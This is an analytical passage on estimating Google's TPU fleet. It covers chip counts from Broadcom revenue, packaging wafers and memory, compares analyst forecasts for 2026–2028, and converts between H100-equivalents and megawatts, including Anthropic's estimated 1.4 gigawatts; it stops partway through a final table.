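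The choice between fiscal and calendar quarters matters more when sales grow quickly. Broadcom shipped about 485,000 TPUs in the fiscal quarter that ended on 3 May 2026 and 800,000 in the next. The calendar quarter from April to June includes 33 days of the first fiscal quarter and 58 of the second, so it contains about 686,000 TPUs if the daily shipment rate was constant within each fiscal quarter. "The second quarter of 2026" can therefore mean 485,000 or 686,000 TPUs, depending on which calendar is used. Someone comparing Broadcom's figures with a statement from Google, whose financial year follows the calendar year, could easily mistake the 41% difference for an error in the model.

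#### The price and score of the 8i

Several of these problems affect an estimate based on Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion for its fourth fiscal quarter. If XPUs are again 73% of that amount and TPUs are again 79% of XPU revenue, TPU revenue will be $12.5 billion. If all of that revenue came from Ironwood chips at $12,000 each, Broadcom would sell 1.04 million chips, or 2.4 million H100e.

But Tan expected high-volume shipments of the 8i to Google in that quarter, and Epoch's price table has no entry for that chip. He said the 8i has more memory than Ironwood, so it probably costs more to make. If the two chips had the same price and half the revenue came from each, the total would be 2.5 million H100e if each 8i counts as 2.6 H100e, or 3.9 million if it counts as 5.1. If the 8i instead cost $15,000, the totals would fall to 2.3 and 3.3 million.

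## Chip counts from factory inputs and analysts' reports

Every TPU contains parts that only a few factories can make. TSMC makes the logic dies on its most advanced production lines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC packages these parts using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the dies and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A forecaster who knows how much of one of these inputs Google used can calculate the number of TPUs by dividing that total by the amount in each chip, without knowing what Google paid Broadcom.

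### From packaging wafers to chips

Packaging is the most useful of the three inputs, because AI chips use most of the world's CoWoS capacity. TSMC makes many interposers on one round wafer, so the calculation is:

chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Epoch AI estimates that the yield, the fraction of packages that work, is 95 to 99% for the type of CoWoS that TPUs use. TSMC and Google don't publish the number of packages per wafer, so Epoch estimates it from the size of the interposer. It gets that size by laying out the dies and the 11 by 11 mm memory stacks, then calculates how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer.

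An Ironwood has eight memory stacks, according to Google's paper *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Suppose, using dimensions invented for this example, that four stacks sit on each side of the compute dies and that the interposer is 48 mm square. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, 21 interposers fit, in a five-by-five grid without its corners. At a yield of 97%, each wafer produces 20.4 working chips on average, so a thousand wafers would make about 20,400 Ironwoods, or 47,500 H100e.

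Varying the yield across its whole range changes the estimated chip count by only 2% in either direction. The size of the interposer has a much larger effect. If it were 52 mm square, only about 16 would fit on a wafer, and the same thousand wafers would make a quarter fewer chips.

The compute from a given number of wafers also depends on which TPUs are made. Epoch estimates that TPUs used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 and, from its revenue model, that Google received about 2.9 million chips that year. That is about 36 chips per wafer, because most were v6e, which is smaller than Ironwood. If all 81,000 wafers had been used for Ironwoods of the invented size, they would have yielded 1.65 million chips but 3.8 million H100e, about 40% more compute than if they had all been used for v6e.

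### Memory and logic wafers

The memory calculation starts from dollars because the best public figures for HBM are market sizes. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs took about 8% of a $35 billion market in 2025, or $2.8 billion. HBM generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip prices. At $15, and with 3% of the memory lost in failed packages, $2.8 billion would supply 940,000 Ironwoods, which have 192 gigabytes each, or 1.9 million v5p chips, which have 96. The Ironwoods would provide 2.2 million H100e of compute, and the v5p chips 0.9 million. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about a fleet's computing power from its memory without already knowing the mix of chips, and the range of HBM prices adds further uncertainty.

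Logic wafer counts are even weaker evidence. Epoch estimates that factories worldwide produced about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025 and that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than those four combined. An error of one percentage point in Google's share of worldwide production would be 38,000 wafers, or about 760,000 Ironwoods at a hypothetical 40 usable dies per wafer and two dies per chip.

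### Is Epoch's components dataset an independent check?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* dataset estimates how much of each input the four designers used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. The model takes the number of chips in Epoch's sales database, which for TPUs comes from Broadcom's revenue, and multiplies it by the wafers and memory each chip needs. The annual figures for Google therefore aren't a separate count of TPUs, since dividing the 81,000 wafers by the wafers per chip returns the chip count from the sales database.

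The model also estimates when each chip used its inputs. It assumes that packaging happens about eight weeks before a sale, so it assigns two thirds of the packaging for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. Estimating packaging at the end of 2025 therefore requires a sales figure for early 2026, which Epoch derived from Broadcom's revenue forecast for the quarter ending in May. Epoch subtracted 40% for networking, assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the rest, and arrived at 441,000 TPUs for January to March 2026, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The 40% figure came from Broadcom's management and supports the earlier suggestion that the XPU share of AI revenue dipped to about 60% that quarter.

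Epoch AI acknowledges that timing assumptions like these make the quarterly shares less reliable than the annual ones. Google's use of CoWoS wafers rose 59%, from 51,000 in 2024 to 81,000 in 2025, but its share of the world's supply fell from about 15% to about 13% because TSMC expanded faster than TPU production did. The 2024 share is calculated from Nvidia's 187,000 wafers, which were 53.4% of that year's supply and therefore imply a total of 350,000.

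#### Comparing wafer estimates

The dataset's results can be checked against other analysts' estimates. Global Semi Research put Google's 2025 demand at about 80,000 wafers, almost the same as Epoch's 81,000. The website SemiWiki also estimated Google's share of CoWoS demand at 13%, and TrendForce estimated its share of HBM by value at 9%, compared with Epoch's 8%.

JP Morgan's figures are higher, at 70,000 wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, but they cover everything Broadcom packages, including chips for Meta. A rough correction is to assume that Google's share of the wafers matched its share of Broadcom's XPU revenue, about 88% in 2024 and 90% in 2025. That leaves 62,000 and 86,000 wafers for TPUs, which is 21% above Epoch's estimate for 2024 but only 7% above it for 2025. The revenue model may therefore undercount chips in 2024. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so it is hard to say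 which estimate is wrong.

TSMC's total CoWoS capacity also limits how many TPUs Google could have made. The four designers used about 87% of that capacity in 2025, which left about 84,000 wafers for everyone else. Even if Google had secretly used all of those, it could only have doubled its TPU count. The limit is loose for the full year but much tighter for the winter of 2024–25, when the four designers used an estimated 98 to 99% of capacity. Google could have packaged many more TPUs than estimated that winter only if Epoch overestimated another designer's chip count or underestimated TSMC's capacity.

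Epoch AI uses Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets to adjust their figures for unfinished and unsold chips. It makes no such adjustment for Google, whose suppliers hold its unfinished chips. Epoch AI says this omission probably understates Google's use of wafers and especially of memory.

### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Counts of TPUs in known data centres have captured only a small fraction of Google's fleet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public reports of large AI machines, estimates that its dataset covers less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Early estimates of the fleet relied on research firms instead. The semiconductor research firm TechInsights found that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023, according to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*. Nvidia shipped 3.8 million data-centre GPUs that year. "Shipped" is used loosely for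 the TPUs, since Google was their only user.

TechInsights based its estimate on the revenue of Broadcom and memory suppliers, so it shares an important input with Epoch's later model, but their counts differ. Epoch's model estimates about 3.3 million TPUs from late 2022 to the end of 2024. Adding TechInsights' 2 million for 2023 to the 2.76 million that the brokerage GF Securities gives for 2024 makes 4.76 million. If all of the additional 1.45 million chips were v5e, they would add about 290,000 H100e. That is large compared with the model's total of 916,000 H100e at the end of 2024, but only 8% of its 3.7 million at the end of 2025.

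A 2024 Epoch AI estimate by You and Owen combined TechInsights' volumes with a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, as of September 2024, Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centres drawing more than a gigawatt. If the whole fleet had been as energy-efficient as the TPU v4, a gigawatt would have powered the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s. Press reports, such as The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*, gave the result as "at least 600,000".

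The later model's figure of 916,000 H100e is about 40% higher than 650,000. The change from 16-bit to 8-bit scoring lowers the v4 chips' score, so it does not explain the increase. Counted in 16-bit, the later figure would be around 950,000, which makes the gap about 300,000 H100e. Three more months of deliveries account for perhaps half of that. Google was spending a little under $2 billion a quarter on TPUs, enough to buy about 140,000 H100e at the v5 chips' price of about $13,000 per H100e. The assumption that every chip was as inefficient as a v4 probably accounts for much of the rest.

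In late 2024, capital spending offered another way to make the estimate. If Google spent two dollars on TPUs for every dollar on Nvidia chips, and each dollar bought as much compute as Microsoft got from Nvidia, Google's total at the end of 2024, including Nvidia chips, would have been 1 to 1.5 million H100e. TPUs would account for two thirds of that, or 670,000 to 1 million H100e, a range that includes the later model's figure. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because both the spending ratio and the compute per dollar were guesses.

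### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Investment banks and research firms publish forecasts of TPU volumes, usually after talking to companies in the Asian supply chain. Some forecasts count the chips factories produce in a year, some count chips shipped, and some count orders.

*Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports that GF Securities forecasts shipments of 4.5 million TPUs in 2026 and 8.84 million in 2027. JPMorgan expects shipments of 3.7 million and 5 million in those years, according to iTiger, and raised its forecast along with its estimate of CoWoS capacity. Morgan Stanley's figures are 5 million for 2027 and 7 million for 2028. *Alphabet could see billions in added revenue from TPU sales* (2025) quotes the bank as describing these as chips "produced", while Fortune (2025) described them as chips that customers would buy.

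The forecasts for 2028 vary most. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) cites Fubon Research as saying that Google plans to order 12 to 15 million TPUs that year. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives a forecast of 4.3 million TPU shipments in 2026 and more than 35 million in 2028, but doesn't name the analysts behind it. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) covers only the TPUs that MediaTek helps to make.

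| Forecaster | What the number counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Chips shipped | 3.7 million | 5 million | |
| GF Securities | Chips shipped | 4.5 million | 8.8 million | |
| Morgan Stanley | Chips produced | | 5 million | 7 million |
| Fubon Research | Planned orders | | | 12–15 million |
| Unnamed, via Rallies | Chips shipped | 4.3 million | | over 35 million |
| Counterpoint Research | Chips shipped, MediaTek only | 0.4 million | | nearly 5 million |

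The faster production grows, the more the number of chips packaged in a year exceeds the number shipped. GF Securities' forecasts work out to an average of 87,000 chips a week in 2026 and 170,000 in 2027. If chips ship eight weeks after packaging, TSMC would package roughly 670,000 more TPUs in 2026 than Google's suppliers ship that year, or about 15% more.

Several of these numbers probably have a common origin. TrendForce relays a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that production will reach 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. These are exactly Morgan Stanley's figures, so it would be a mistake to count the report as a second confirmation. The forecasts also go out of date quickly. Parameter reports that GF Securities had raised its 2027 forecast from 6 million to 7.9 million, and by August the forecast had reached 8.84 million.

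#### Checking the forecasts for 2026

Broadcom's revenue gives a rough check on the 2026 forecasts. Epoch's estimates, 441,000 chips for the first calendar quarter plus later shipments, give a total of about 3.1 million TPUs for the year if Broadcom sells Ironwoods until the end of December at the rate implied by its fourth-quarter forecast. Adding Counterpoint's 400,000 from MediaTek makes 3.5 million. This is close to JPMorgan's forecast and about a million below GF Securities', although faster growth in November and December would narrow the gap with GF.

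At the 8t's inferred score, MediaTek's 400,000 chips would add about 1.3 million H100e to the year's total. Counterpoint says that Google buys the HBM for these chips itself to avoid Broadcom's 15 to 20% markup. MediaTek's revenue will therefore leave out one of the chip's most expensive parts, making it hard to estimate the number of chips from that revenue.

#### Can factories make 35 million TPUs?

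The 2028 forecasts can be checked against packaging capacity. Epoch's sources expect TSMC to have capacity for 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026, or about 1.2 million a year. At 20.4 chips per wafer, as in the invented Ironwood example, 7 million TPUs would need 29% of that capacity, 15 million would need 61%, and 35 million would need 143%. Nvidia also needs CoWoS capacity. TSMC will have more by 2028, but later TPUs may also need larger interposers, since Shilov reports that the ninth generation has four compute dies.

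The 35 million figure also conflicts with forecasts for the whole market. Counterpoint expects MediaTek's nearly 5 million chips to be 26% of all custom AI accelerators shipped in 2028, which implies about 19 million across all companies. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecast that the total would pass 15 million that year. Perhaps the unnamed analysts counted pieces of silicon, in which case 35 million dies at four per chip would be fewer than 9 million TPUs. That is a guess, and without a named source or a method, the number is weak evidence.

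Packaging wafers will become a less complete measure if Google moves some production away from TSMC. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google has chosen an Intel process, EMIB-T, for its next generation of TPUs. According to *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026), TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. A forecast based only on CoWoS would miss those chips. They may also arrive late, because Counterpoint said in April 2026 that the Intel process was still in qualification and would not enter mass production before late 2027.

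Converting the 2026 forecasts to H100e is fairly safe because Ironwood makes up most of the chips. At 2.33 H100e each, 3.7 to 4.5 million chips, including those that go to Anthropic and other customers, would be 8.6 to 10.5 million H100e. Converting the 2028 forecasts is mostly guesswork. Morgan Stanley's 7 million chips would be 16 million H100e if they performed like Ironwood and 22 million if they performed like the 8t, and a ninth-generation chip with four compute dies could convert at a higher rate than either.

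## From a chip's rated power to H100-equivalents per megawatt

Estimates based on revenue or factory inputs give a number of chips, but companies usually describe their data centres in megawatts. To compare the two, a forecaster needs to know how much computing power a megawatt supports. Epoch AI puts this at about 1,009 H100e per megawatt of IT power for Google's TPUs from the v5 chips onwards. The figure has two main inputs, the rated power of each chip and the power the surrounding equipment needs. Google has published neither, so both are estimates.

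### Adding up the generations

Epoch multiplies a chip's thermal design power (TDP) by 1.742 to get its share of IT power. The extra 74% covers the host processors, memory and network. For one type of chip:

H100e per megawatt = H100e per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (TDP in watts × 1.742)

Ironwood has a TDP of 960 watts in Epoch's data, so each chip accounts for 1,672 watts of IT power. At 2.33 H100e per chip, a megawatt of IT power used only for Ironwood provides 1,394 H100e.

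For the whole fleet, Epoch weights each generation by its total IT power (the number of chips times the IT power per chip). This is the same as dividing the fleet's total H100e by its total IT power. The table uses the TDPs and chip counts in Epoch AI's sales data. The data stop on 2 November 2025, so the table extends the chip counts to the end of December at the rate of the last few weeks of data.

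| Generation | TDP | IT power per chip | Chips | Total IT power | Total H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | 225 W | 392 W | 2,358,000 | 924 MW | 468,000 | 507 |
| v5p | 540 W | 941 W | 665,000 | 625 MW | 308,000 | 493 |
| v6e | 380 W | 662 W | 2,722,000 | 1,802 MW | 2,525,000 | 1,401 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 960 W | 1,672 W | 133,000 | 222 MW | 309,000 | 1,394 |
| Fleet | | | 5,877,000 | 3,573 MW | 3,611,000 | 1,011 |

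The result, 1,011, almost exactly matches Epoch's figure. It would be 963 without the extension to December, because nearly all the chips from the last two months are v6e or Ironwood.

The v5 chips provide about 500 H100e per megawatt and the later ones about 1,400. The v5 chips use 43% of the fleet's IT power and supply 22% of its compute, so the fleet average depends heavily on how many of them are still running. If Google had switched off every v5e, the average would rise to 1,186. There is no sign that it has, and *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) reports that the average utilisation of v5e chips rose by 72% between October 2024 and January 2026.

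The v4 chips, which Epoch leaves out, supply 1% of the compute but would add more than 4% to the IT power. Including them lowers fleet efficiency to 976 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

Fleet efficiency also changes as Google adds chips. Another million Ironwoods would raise the average from 1,011 to 1,133 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The figure of 1,009 therefore applies to the fleet at the end of 2025 and would understate compute per megawatt in later years.

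### Where the factor of 1.742 comes from

The factor is based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell chips along with their processors, memory and internal network. Epoch puts its server power at 1,833 watts per chip, or about 132 kilowatts for the cabinet. Each chip has a TDP of about 1,200 watts, so server power is 1.53 times chip power.

Some equipment sits outside the cabinets, such as the switches that connect them and the computers that manage the cluster. Epoch AI allows another 14% for it, taken from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 installation. The whole calculation is:

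1,833 W × 1.14 ÷ 1,200 W ≈ 1.74

Epoch AI applies this factor to all servers that don't use Nvidia chips, according to the methodology for its data centre database. It is a convenient stand-in for TPUs because Google publishes no equivalent ratings.

Differences between TPU racks and Nvidia's could make the true overhead smaller. TPUs pass data directly to their neighbours, so their racks don't need the separate switch chips that Nvidia's do. Between racks, Google uses optical circuit switches, which redirect light with mirrors. These typically use less power than ordinary switches because they don't convert the light into electrical signals and back (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *TPUv7*).

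On the other hand, most TPUs have much lower power ratings than a Blackwell chip. A v5e is rated at 225 watts, so the fixed power draw of a host processor and its memory adds more overhead per watt of chip power.

#### Trying other factors

The estimate depends on which Nvidia machine is used as the model, because the ratio of IT power to TDP varies between machines. An H100 in a standard eight-chip server accounts for 1,453 watts of IT power, 2.08 times its 700-watt TDP. For the GB300, the successor to the GB200, the ratio is only 1.58. Epoch AI used a factor of 1.82 in an earlier dataset of AI clusters. That factor would give the TPU fleet 966 H100e per megawatt.

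*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct test, because it reports Google's own measurements of the average power of TPU machines across its data centres. A v6e machine, which has eight TPUs and one host, drew 2,173 watts on average. The TPUs drew 153 watts each, or 1,224 watts together, which leaves 949 watts for the host. The machine drew 1.78 times as much power as its TPUs. The ratio was 1.64 for v5p and 2.22 for v5e, so all three were above Nvidia's 1.53.

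These ratios come from average operation, but the factor has to describe machines at full power. When the TPUs work harder, the host probably draws more power too, but not in proportion. It therefore makes sense to calculate fleet efficiency under two extreme assumptions, that the host's power either stays at its measured average or rises in proportion to the TPUs' power. Both calculations keep the 14% for other equipment. The study doesn't cover Ironwood, so both use the v5p's host figures for it.

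| Basis for the overhead | IT power ÷ TDP | TPU fleet, H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's measurements, host power constant | 1.52 on average | 1,160 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.58 | 1,110 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Epoch's choice) | 1.74 | 1,009 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.08 | 847 |
| Google's measurements, host power rising with the TPUs | 2.12 on average | 830 |

Epoch's figure is close to the middle of the range from Google's measurements, so the borrowed factor looks reasonable, with an error of perhaps 15 to 20% in either direction. Epoch allows for similar uncertainty when it combines TPUs and Nvidia chips into a single efficiency, which could be as much as 20% lower or 25% higher.

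### TPUs compared with other chips

The table below compares TPUs with Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Trainium2. The A100 is the H100's predecessor. The Nvidia blend has 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip, Epoch's estimate of the mix OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

| Chip | TDP | IT power per chip | IT power ÷ TDP | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 340 W | 592 W | 1.74 | 235 |
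| TPU v5e | 225 W | 392 W | 1.74 | 507 |
| TPU v5p | 540 W | 941 W | 1.74 | 493 |
| TPU v6e | 380 W | 662 W | 1.74 | 1,401 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 960 W | 1,672 W | 1.74 | 1,394 |
| TPU fleet, v5 onwards | | | 1.74 | 1,009 |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 926 W | 2.32 | 340 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1,453 W | 2.08 | 690 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,200 W | 2,090 W | 1.74 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,400 W | 2,216 W | 1.58 | 1,140 |
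| Nvidia blend | | | | 945 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 871 W | 1.74 | 754 |

The estimate of H100-equivalents per megawatt is 7% higher for the TPU fleet than for the Nvidia blend. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the overhead factor, so it doesn't establish that Google gets more computing power out of a megawatt than companies that use Nvidia chips. Because the two estimates are so close, a forecaster who doesn't know how a site divides its power between TPUs and Nvidia chips can use a figure near 1,000 without much error.

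Ironwood provides twice as many H100e per megawatt as the H100 and 15% more than the GB200. Because the same overhead factor is assumed for Ironwood and the GB200, the 15% lead depends entirely on the estimate of Ironwood's TDP. It would disappear if the true TDP were about 1,105 watts instead of 960. The Trainium2 figure of 871 watts isn't independent either, because it is exactly the chip's 500-watt TDP multiplied by 1.742.

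Epoch's use of INT8 ratings also raises the older TPUs' scores. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* compares Ironwood with v5p in FP8, where v5p runs at half its INT8 rate, and reports that Ironwood has 5.6 times the peak performance per watt. Using Epoch's scores, the ratio is 2.8. If every TPU before Ironwood were counted at its FP8 rate, as is appropriate for FP8 training, the fleet would provide only about 550 H100e per megawatt, less than a fleet of only H100s.

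### How reliable are the TPU power ratings?

Google has not published a TDP for Ironwood, and Epoch AI said it could not find one for v5p for its earlier dataset. The figures of 960 watts for Ironwood and 540 watts for v5p are therefore third-party estimates.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* comes closest to giving an official figure. It reports that an Ironwood pod has 123 times the TDP of a v2 pod, and a v5p pod has 67 times. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips and a v5p pod has 8,960, so each Ironwood chip has about 1.78 times the TDP of a v5p chip. Epoch's figures have the same ratio (960 ÷ 540 = 1.78).

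This agreement supports the ratios between Epoch's TDPs, but it can't confirm their absolute values. If all of the TDPs were 10% too high, the ratios would be unchanged and the true fleet efficiency would be 10% higher. The v4 fits slightly less well. Applying the pod ratios to Epoch's 340 watts for v4 would put Ironwood at about 930 watts.

The v6e rating matters most for the fleet at the end of 2025 because v6e accounts for half of the IT power. The Google paper covers only training chips, so it leaves v6e out. Patel and colleagues say v6e doubled v5p's peak performance at significantly lower power, on the same manufacturing process and with a similar area of silicon. Epoch's figure of 380 watts, compared with 540 for v5p, fits that description, but many other figures would too.

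Google's measurements give a rough lower limit on the v6e's TDP. Schneider and colleagues ran two training jobs on 32 machines of each type, and in the more demanding one a v6e machine averaged 3,156 watts. If the host drew its usual 949 watts, each TPU averaged 276 watts, so its TDP must be higher than that. The fleet would provide 1,131 H100e per megawatt if the TDP were 300 watts, and 925 if it were 450 watts.

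Ironwood also has more than one power limit. Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*, describes a "baseline TDP" that a rack can sustain continuously and a "High TDP" mode for bursts of about a tenth of a second. His slides give no wattage for either. The baseline better matches Epoch's definition of TDP as the highest sustained draw. An outside estimate that mistakenly used the higher limit would understate Ironwood's efficiency.

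### What TPUs draw in practice

TPUs draw far less power on average than their rated power. The table compares the averages that Schneider and colleagues measured with the rated power of the same equipment. Their measurements include the host but not the network or the rest of the rack, so the rated power here is TDP × 1.53, without the extra 14%.

| Chip | Average per TPU, without host | Average per TPU, with share of host | Rated power, with share of host | Average ÷ rated |
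|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 164 W | 292 W | 520 W | 56% |
| TPU v5e | 66 W | 146 W | 344 W | 43% |
| TPU v5p | 331 W | 544 W | 826 W | 66% |
| TPU v6e | 153 W | 272 W | 581 W | 47% |

One reason for the gap is that some machines are idle at any given moment. An idle machine still uses about 60% of its average power, but that is much less than it uses when busy. A program that keeps the multipliers waiting for data from memory or other chips also uses less power than one that keeps them fully occupied. Even in the more demanding of the two training jobs, v6e and v5e machines drew only 60 to 70% of their rated power.

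The average for v6e may be low partly because Google measured it when the chip was new, in October 2024 according to Huang and Patterson. They found that its emissions per operation had fallen by 20% by January 2026, and they attribute the improvement in Google's fleet partly to keeping the chips busier. Busier chips draw more power, so the current average for v6e is probably above 272 watts.

#### Ironwood's average power

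Google hasn't published Ironwood's average power in watts, but its carbon figures allow a rough estimate. Huang and Patterson measured emissions from electricity in January 2026. Without credit for clean energy purchases, they found 712 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per billion billion operations for v5p and 195 grams for Ironwood. Both figures use the same carbon intensity of electricity, so v5p used 3.65 times as much energy per operation as Ironwood. Each Ironwood performed about five times as many operations per second as a v5p, so its average power was 5 ÷ 3.65, or about 1.4 times, that of a v5p.

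Applying this to the v5p's average of 544 watts gives about 745 watts for Ironwood, including its share of the host, or about half of its rated 1,469 watts. The estimate is rough because the "five times" figure is rounded and the v5p average is from an earlier date. It is also weak evidence of Ironwood's TDP, because a chip can have a low average simply by spending more time waiting.

#### Which figure to use

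An estimate of how many chips a site can hold should use rated power, because the operator has to supply enough electricity for the moments when all the chips work at once. Those moments are common in AI training, where thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together. The operator can't count on one part of a pod being idle while another is busy. Google's Ironwood presentation at Hot Chips 2025 describes the load of large training runs swinging by megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds.

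Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and uses only Ironwood chips. At the rated 1,672 watts per chip, it can power about 60,000 chips, or 139,000 H100e. A forecaster who used the average of 745 watts, plus 14% for other equipment, would get 118,000 chips, nearly doubling the estimate.

A company's reported annual energy use can lead to the opposite mistake. It gives average power, so dividing that by a chip's rated power would miss about half the chips.

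Google may be able to fit somewhat more chips into a site than their power ratings imply. Makhija says Google caps the power of its TPUs so that jobs can't exceed the data centre's limits, and that the target is for a rack to respond in under 15 milliseconds. A reliable cap would let Google install chips whose combined ratings exceed the site's supply and slow them down on the rare occasions when they all reach their limits at once. Makhija doesn't say whether Google does this, but if it does, the true number of H100e per megawatt of capacity would be higher than 1,009.

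### From H100-equivalents back to gigawatts

Epoch's central estimate for Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025 is 3.73 million H100e. At 1,009 H100e per megawatt, the fleet would need 3.7 gigawatts of IT power to run every delivered chip, including those Google had not yet installed, at its rated power.

The 90% interval for the fleet, 3.07 to 4.55 million H100e, corresponds to 3.0 to 4.5 gigawatts. Holding the fleet at 3.73 million and varying only the overhead, so that a megawatt supports between 1,160 and 830 H100e, gives almost the same range, 3.2 to 4.5 gigawatts. Uncertainty about the equipment around the chips therefore affects the power estimate nearly as much as uncertainty about the size of the fleet.

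Epoch assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak load for companies such as Google, which brings facility power to 4.4 gigawatts. Google reported a lower PUE of 1.09 for 2025, but that is an average over the year, and cooling needs more power on hot days.

Epoch AI has used both 2 and 2.5 as multipliers from TDP to facility power because it assumes different PUEs for different operators. Multiplying 1.742 by a PUE of 1.2 gives 2.1, and multiplying it by 1.4, the PUE Epoch uses for operators outside the largest cloud companies, gives 2.4.

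Average IT power would be about 1.8 gigawatts, half of the rated total. This figure comes from multiplying the measured average power per chip by the number of chips in each generation, using 745 watts for Ironwood and allowing 14% for other equipment.

#### What a power figure can test

A reliable figure for the power of Google's TPUs would be a good check on how much Google has spent on them, because all recent generations cost about the same per watt. At the median prices from the revenue model, $1 billion buys 83 megawatts of TDP in v5e chips, 90 in v5p, 94 in v6e or 82 in Ironwood. Epoch has also found almost no trend over time in the cost per watt of AI chips across the industry.

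The same figure would be of very little use for estimating the production mix. Spending the same money on v6e instead of v5p almost triples the compute but adds only 4% to the rated power. The 3.7 gigawatts would support about 1.8 million H100e if all the chips were v5 generation and about 5.2 million if they were all v6e or Ironwood.

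## Gigawatt figures from companies, contracts and electricity use

Converting a company's stated power into H100-equivalents takes only one multiplication. But companies often announce gigawatts years before the hardware runs, and sometimes the only available figure comes from a competitor.

### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

Anthropic rented its chips mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and the most useful figure for its computing power at the end of that year comes from its rival OpenAI. In a memo to its own investors, OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of what it claimed for itself. Epoch AI converts this to H100e using three inputs:

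- **Power.** Epoch treats the figure as IT power but allows for a large error. The median is 1,377 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 992 to 1,889.
- **Chips.** Amazon's Trainium2 chips account for 52% of the power, with an interval of 35 to 70%. Nvidia chips and TPUs make up the rest.
- **Efficiency.** Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia chips and TPUs share a single value of 977, halfway between 945 for Nvidia's chips and 1,009 for Google's TPU fleet.

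The blended efficiency is the average of the two values, weighted by power:

0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per megawatt

Epoch's simulation varies every input and produces a slightly higher median of 865 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

The Trainium2 share comes from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. At 871 watts of IT power each, they account for 610 megawatts, or 44% of the total. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, would raise the share to about 64%. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, or about 870 megawatts, though some probably started running after 2025.

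The estimate doesn't depend much on this share. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Moving the power from the bottom of its range to the top, with efficiency held at 865, nearly doubles the estimate, from 860,000 to 1.63 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor Anthropic look small to investors. Epoch still thinks OpenAI was almost certainly right that it had more computing power, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* attributes the 1.4 gigawatts to Anthropic itself, which would make the figure much stronger evidence if true, but Epoch's account of the memo is more detailed and more credible.

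Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If it also had 42% as much power, it would have had about 0.8 gigawatts, or 690,000 H100e. But Epoch estimates that the two Amazon sites alone gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, which would leave little or nothing for the TPUs and Nvidia chips it also rented. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper.

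The estimate doesn't separate TPUs from Nvidia chips, so it gives little information about how many TPUs Anthropic used, but it does suggest an upper limit. If the whole non-Trainium share of 660 megawatts had been TPUs, they would have provided about 670,000 H100e, or 18% of Google's estimated TPU fleet.

### What one gigawatt can mean

The table converts one gigawatt of Ironwood chips under different readings of "gigawatt". The average-draw figure is based on the rough estimate of 745 watts per Ironwood, with allowances for other equipment and cooling.

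| What the gigawatt measures | Ironwood chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips alone | 1.04 million | 2.4 million |
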